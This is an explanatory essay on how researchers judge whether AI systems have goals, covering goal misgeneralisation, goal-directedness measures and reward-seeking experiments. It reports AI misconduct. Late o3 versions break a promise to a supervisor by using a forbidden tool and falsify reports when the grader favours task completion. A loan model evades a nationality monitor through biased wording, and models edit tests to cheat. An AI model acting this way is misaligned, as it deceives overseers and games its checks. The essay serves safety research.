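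Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious about moral claims. "Torture is wrong" would enter the data as a record that a particular person said so, which philosophers of every school can accept. If moral claims are true or false, Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the truth about them. Their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value.

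The people who design the labelling still have to take a position in a philosophical dispute, because they must decide whether "torture is wrong" is more like a factual claim or a preference such as "red is the best colour". The Predictor must estimate whether a factual claim is true, but when someone merely expresses a preference, there is nothing further to estimate. LawZero says the Predictor could forecast whether an action would violate a given moral principle without caring about the principle. A hospital could therefore ask whether an operation would breach a patient's right to refuse, but only after deciding that patients have that right.

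### Characters with goals

Language models complicate the question because the text they predict is full of people with goals. Suppose a base model, trained only to predict text, receives the opening of a poisoner's diary. A good continuation will contain plans to poison someone. Given the opening of a nurse's diary instead, the same model will produce plans to care for patients. The goals in the text change with the prompt, so they describe the character and don't show that the model has goals of its own.

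If someone connects the model to an online pharmacy, and software places whatever orders the diary says the poisoner will make, those orders are real. The harm to the victim is the same whether the goal belonged to the network or to a character.

Scientist AI would not remove this possibility completely. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the Predictor how likely each word is to come next in a text. A program that did this repeatedly could write the rest of the poisoner's diary. But if asked directly whether the poison is dangerous, the Predictor should give its own estimate, whereas a base model might give the poisoner's answer.

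Developers train most chatbots to predict text and then fine-tune them with rewards for good answers, so an argument that pure predictors lack goals doesn't apply to them. LawZero argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the consequences of its answers, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what it says.

### Predictors inside agents

A predictor becomes part of an agent when someone uses its output to choose actions. A short program that orders the treatment with the lowest expected loss is enough to make this happen. Reversing the signs of the losses would make the program order the treatment that previously had the highest expected loss, without changing the probabilities. The whole system has a goal in both cases, and the losses define it.

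A committee would behave in the same way as the program if it asked for a forecast of every option and always took the one with the best expected result. The answer to a question may also be a plan. The forum post on Scientist AI warns that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor in the newer design only assigns probabilities to statements, but software that searched for the plan with the highest predicted chance of success could choose the same plan. Bengio and colleagues would put any such agency in software that people can inspect, and use the Predictor to block dangerous actions.

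Using forecasts to choose actions can also give the forecaster a reason to mislead. Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients and treatment B 10%, and a hospital always gives the treatment with the higher forecast. If the forecaster tells the truth, the hospital chooses A and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.67. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 5%, the hospital chooses B, so the false claim about A is never tested, and an honest forecast for B has an expected log loss of only 0.33.

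As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem can prevent a decision-maker from using such forecasts to choose the best action. One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, which here means sometimes giving patients the worse treatment. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game and shows that this can overcome the 2010 result. Boeken and colleagues discuss scores that depend on the decision-maker's utility, so that the forecaster scores well when the patient does well. That would remove the incentive to misreport treatment A, but it would also reward the forecaster for particular outcomes, which consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid.

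Understating the benefit of treatment A would not improve the training score of a predictor trained on fixed records of both treatments. But if the hospital followed the predictor's forecasts and later retrained it on the results, an accidental underestimate of A's benefit could last indefinitely, because the new records would contain only patients who had received treatment B.

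## What evidence would show that a trained system has a goal?

If an engineer writes a program that orders the treatment with the lowest expected loss, anyone can find the program's goal by reading the code. This doesn't work for a trained neural network, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. People also mean different things when they ask what a network's goal is.

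### Four things people call a system's goal

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. At least four things could count as this agent's goal:

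| What "goal" may mean | In the coin game |
|---|---|
| The training loss or reward | A reward for touching the coin |
| What the designers wanted | An agent that collects the coin wherever it is |
| The utility function that best predicts the behaviour | A utility for reaching the right-hand end |
| A state inside the system that steers it | Perhaps a representation of the end of the level, or perhaps only a habit of moving right |

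Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that nobody intended. The agent here still jumped over obstacles, so it hadn't stopped working. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this failure to that of a pneumonia classifier, which also did well in training for the wrong reason, because it had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

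In the coin game, the training procedure used the reward to strengthen whatever computations had led to the coin. Since running right always led there, the reward couldn't distinguish between aiming for the coin and aiming to run right. Using a reward or loss in training therefore doesn't make it the system's own goal. A system could in principle represent its loss and act to reduce it, but being trained on that loss doesn't establish that it does. Its exact goal would also be unclear. A system that aimed to predict well would behave differently from one that aimed to make a number in the computer's memory low, which might tamper with the memory to do so.

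Evolution provides a parallel. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we could say every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, but we don't expect animals to think about fitness; they think about food, danger and mates.

A state can steer a system without representing any outcome. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. One example is a rule that makes a robot grab rubbish whenever its rubbish detector fires. The robot might have no representation of a clean room and might not look for rubbish it couldn't see. Whether to call the rule a goal is partly a matter of definition, but for prediction, what matters is how the robot would behave if somebody hid the rubbish in a cupboard.

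### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't trace its calculations, but can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this view, on which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. Other philosophers require more, such as an internal structure that represents what the system believes.

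People adopt the stance easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Being easy to describe in terms of goals is therefore weak evidence that a system has them. We also need to know whether that description predicts better than one without goals.

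In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed using Bayes' theorem to check whether a system has a goal. They compare hypotheses that the system is a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with hypotheses that it is an *agent*, which chooses actions that lead to some goal but occasionally makes mistakes. The probability that a system is an agent rises when the agent hypotheses predict its behaviour better than the device hypotheses do.

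Suppose a player in a game like CoinRun meets a wall and steps up to get round it. An agent aiming for the right-hand end would have, say, a 95% chance of doing this. A device that moves right 95% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three other directions at random, would have a 1.7% chance. The step multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 57. But a device with the rule "move right, or up if there is a wall" would be just as likely to step up as the agent. With enough rules, a device can imitate any agent, so the result depends on which devices and goals we consider, and on how much less probable we think a long list of rules is than a short one.

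### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that also builds on Dennett. It takes a set *U* of candidate utility functions and finds the one that best predicts the system's policy π:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{u \in U}\;\max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{u,\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

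Here π<sub>*u*,β</sub> is a policy that favours actions with higher utility but is otherwise as random as possible (hence "maximum entropy" in the measure's name), and β determines how strongly it favours them. If the system chose at random, each of the |*A*| available actions would have probability 1/|*A*|. The score therefore measures how much better we predict the system by attributing a goal to it than by guessing.

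Take a simplified coin game in which the player starts in the middle of a corridor and goes either left or right. Suppose an agent goes right 95% of the time, wherever the coin is. The highest possible score is ln 2, or 0.69:

| Candidate goal | Coin always on the right | Coin on the left half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 0.49 | 0 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two goals have the same score in training, so the measure can't separate them until we move the coin. But if the coin had been the only goal we considered, we would have concluded from the second column that the agent had no goal.

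A set of candidate goals can also be too large. If we include the goal "go right", a jammed switch that always signals "right" gets the maximum score of 0.69. If we include a goal for every possible pattern of behaviour, everything that behaves predictably is fully goal-directed. This is the same ambiguity between planners and rewards. MacDermott and colleagues address it by measuring goal-directedness relative to variables that the researcher chooses, such as where the player ends up. If the system can't influence those variables, its score is zero. A predictor trained on old hospital records would therefore score zero for any goal about whether the patients in those records recovered.

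A low score can also mean that a system is bad at pursuing its goal. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who tried to correct for this by measuring goal-directedness relative to the system's abilities.

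### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in language models in 2025. They described pairs of outcomes, asked each model which it preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

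where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found that larger models chose more consistently, so that a single utility function fitted their choices better.

This is evidence that a utility function can summarise the models' answers. It is weaker evidence that the models would act on those utilities. A network that had learned how a certain kind of person talks about values could rank outcomes consistently in that person's voice and do nothing to bring about the ones it ranked higher. The researchers also chose which outcomes to compare and required the models to pick one from each pair.

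The order of the options matters too. Suppose a model picks outcome *X* 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. We could fit a utility difference to the average, 65%, although the model doesn't pick *X* at that rate in either order. A model that always picked the first option would average 50%, the same as one that was indifferent. Wording can have a similar effect. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that language models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable across formats. Consistency within one format is therefore not enough to show that a model has stable preferences.

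Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let people and models choose their own goals in a game where players pick one of six potions and try to discover its recipe. The 175 human players gradually explored different potions, though nobody paid them extra for learning the recipes. Most of the five models either kept using one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. The models still differed from people when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, so the differences didn't depend on the potion story.

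A model that repeatedly brews the same potion might have the goal of succeeding on every turn, while the people were trying to learn. Or it might be continuing a pattern, since each prompt included its earlier choices. Rewarding the model for discovering new recipes would help to separate these explanations, because only a model that responded to incentives should start exploring.

### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

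Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell whether a language model has a goal. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We usually have a good idea of what animals want. A dog that runs to an empty bowl probably wants food, so it probably believes there is some in the bowl. With a language model, we may know neither the desires nor the beliefs, in which case we can't infer either from an action alone.

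Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a dangerous drug is safe. It might "believe" this and aim to inform the patient, or it might represent the danger correctly and aim to sell the drug. It might be playing a salesman because something in the prompt suggested one. Or it might have a habit of reassuring people, with no particular aim. Asking it again in another context may not show which explanation is right, because a language model's beliefs seem to depend on context much more than a person's do. The chatbot also often does nothing but talk, so we can't check its words against its other actions.

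Smith and colleagues describe a model that another research team trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to summarise the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. This behaviour could be a plan to deceive the monitor, or a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues suspect the reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but think it would take further investigation to tell which it is.

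The argument is a convincing reason not to infer a goal from a single transcript, but it doesn't show that there is no goal to find. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If someone says they left their keycard at home, we can predict that they will look there, even if there is no fact about whether they believed it was in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

Experiments can reduce the uncertainty further. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the first, simpler explanation becomes more likely. Researchers could similarly test an AI system by changing what it believes and observing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the system had the supposed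 goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues used such a test to find out whether models aim to please their graders, the automated processes that score their answers in training. They call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. An AI that played a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a coding test because the grader would probably notice, in which case it would be seeking reward while behaving as its designers intended.

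In most situations, a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers want behave the same way, because graders mostly reward what developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore created a conflict by training copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one version, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other version, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party liked, so that the models couldn't imitate an AI in the text.

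Including both parties was important because, in early tests, a model that learned only what one party wanted sometimes assumed that the others wanted it too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well either, because models could recognise the test. One model chose to follow users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version hadn't learned its target well.

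They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

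The most striking result concerns honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise:

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

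Switching from the second set of documents to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and by about 68 for the late one. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The experiment doesn't show why the late version followed the grader. That version might pursue reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers included. Training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs, though that alone wouldn't easily explain why the late version responded so differently from the early one.

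It is also unclear how general the result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the documents failed to change its beliefs.

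### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Knowing how developers trained a system can also make some goals more plausible than others. Højmark and colleagues obtained two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. In one comparison of coding styles, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

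Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the argument that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, supports this argument with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at first.

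A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that in each environment a model can succeed either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader wants. At first, each habit is 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Every round of training doubles the weight of both strategies for that environment, and there are 20 rounds in total:

| Environments | Doublings of each habit | Doublings of reward-seeking | Habit : reward-seeking |
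|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 : 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 1 : 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | about 1 : 33 |

Training reinforces reward-seeking in every round, but it reinforces each habit only in the rounds from that habit's own environment. This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to the others, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out. If nothing carried over, reward-seeking would double only five times in each of four environments and would stay rare. The commenter adds that reward-seeking might improve faster than a habit, because thinking about the reward can help a model discover new ways to get it.

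The same calculation would apply to any other strategy that works everywhere, such as trying to do what the developers want. If graders always rewarded what developers wanted, both strategies would double 20 times, and their starting frequencies would decide which was more common. Variety in training favours general strategies over narrow habits, but to predict which general strategy becomes most common, we need to know where graders and developers disagree. Training history can make a goal more or less likely before anyone tests the system, but it can't show that a particular system has acquired it.

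### Looking inside the system

Arghal and colleagues combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internals. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through square grids to a goal, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floors to mazes. The model made the best possible move every time on open floors but only 67% of the time in the hardest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout rather than following a habit such as preferring to go right.

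In other tests, the assigned goal didn't explain all of the model's behaviour. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always picked it up. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the instruction in the prompt wasn't the only influence on what it did.

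They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with a slightly wrong map. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

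Another probe predicted the model's next move with 42% accuracy before the model began to reason in writing and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7% of the time, though guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

A probe can find information that the system never uses. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They conclude that establishing a causal link between the internal maps and the behaviour remains an open problem.

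Others have had more success with this kind of intervention. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic weakened an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. If an internal state steers a system, changing that state should change the system's behaviour in the direction the supposed goal predicts, and these tests come closer to showing that.

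Many models also write out their reasoning, but this is incomplete evidence of their goals. A late version of o3 wrote that it would promise not to use the editing tool and then use it. Yet in a set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Smith and colleagues add that a future model might learn to leave its plans out of its written reasoning if they would give it away.

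### From "as if" to a causal claim

How much evidence we need depends on what we want to claim:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A goal predicts behaviour in familiar situations | The system acts there *as if* it had the goal | Other goals or habits that predict the same behaviour |
| The goal still predicts behaviour after the situation changes | The same description for a wider range of situations | Rivals that nobody has tested |
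| Changing a belief changes behaviour as the goal predicts | The belief helps to cause the behaviour | What further end the behaviour serves |
| A probe finds a representation of the goal | The system contains the information | Whether the system uses it |
| Changing that representation redirects behaviour | The representation helps to steer the system | Whether it does so in other situations |

A hospital that wants to predict which drug its software will order tomorrow may need only an "as if" description, provided that tomorrow's patients resemble those in the tests. It needs more if it is worried about situations it can't test, such as what the software would do when nobody is checking its orders. Two systems with the same record could behave differently in those situations, and knowing which internal states produced that record would help to tell them apart. Even a well-supported claim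 about which states cause the behavior may hold only for some prompts, since different states can steer a language model when it writes code and when it talks to patients.

None of this evidence shows whether a goal is good. If the late version of o3 keeps a promise because it has learned that the grader rewards honesty, it behaves honestly, but its developers would want it to stay honest when the grader rewards something else. Researchers might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a medical system steers towards longer survival in every hospital where they test it. A patient who had refused an operation could accept their findings and still object to the system's goal.
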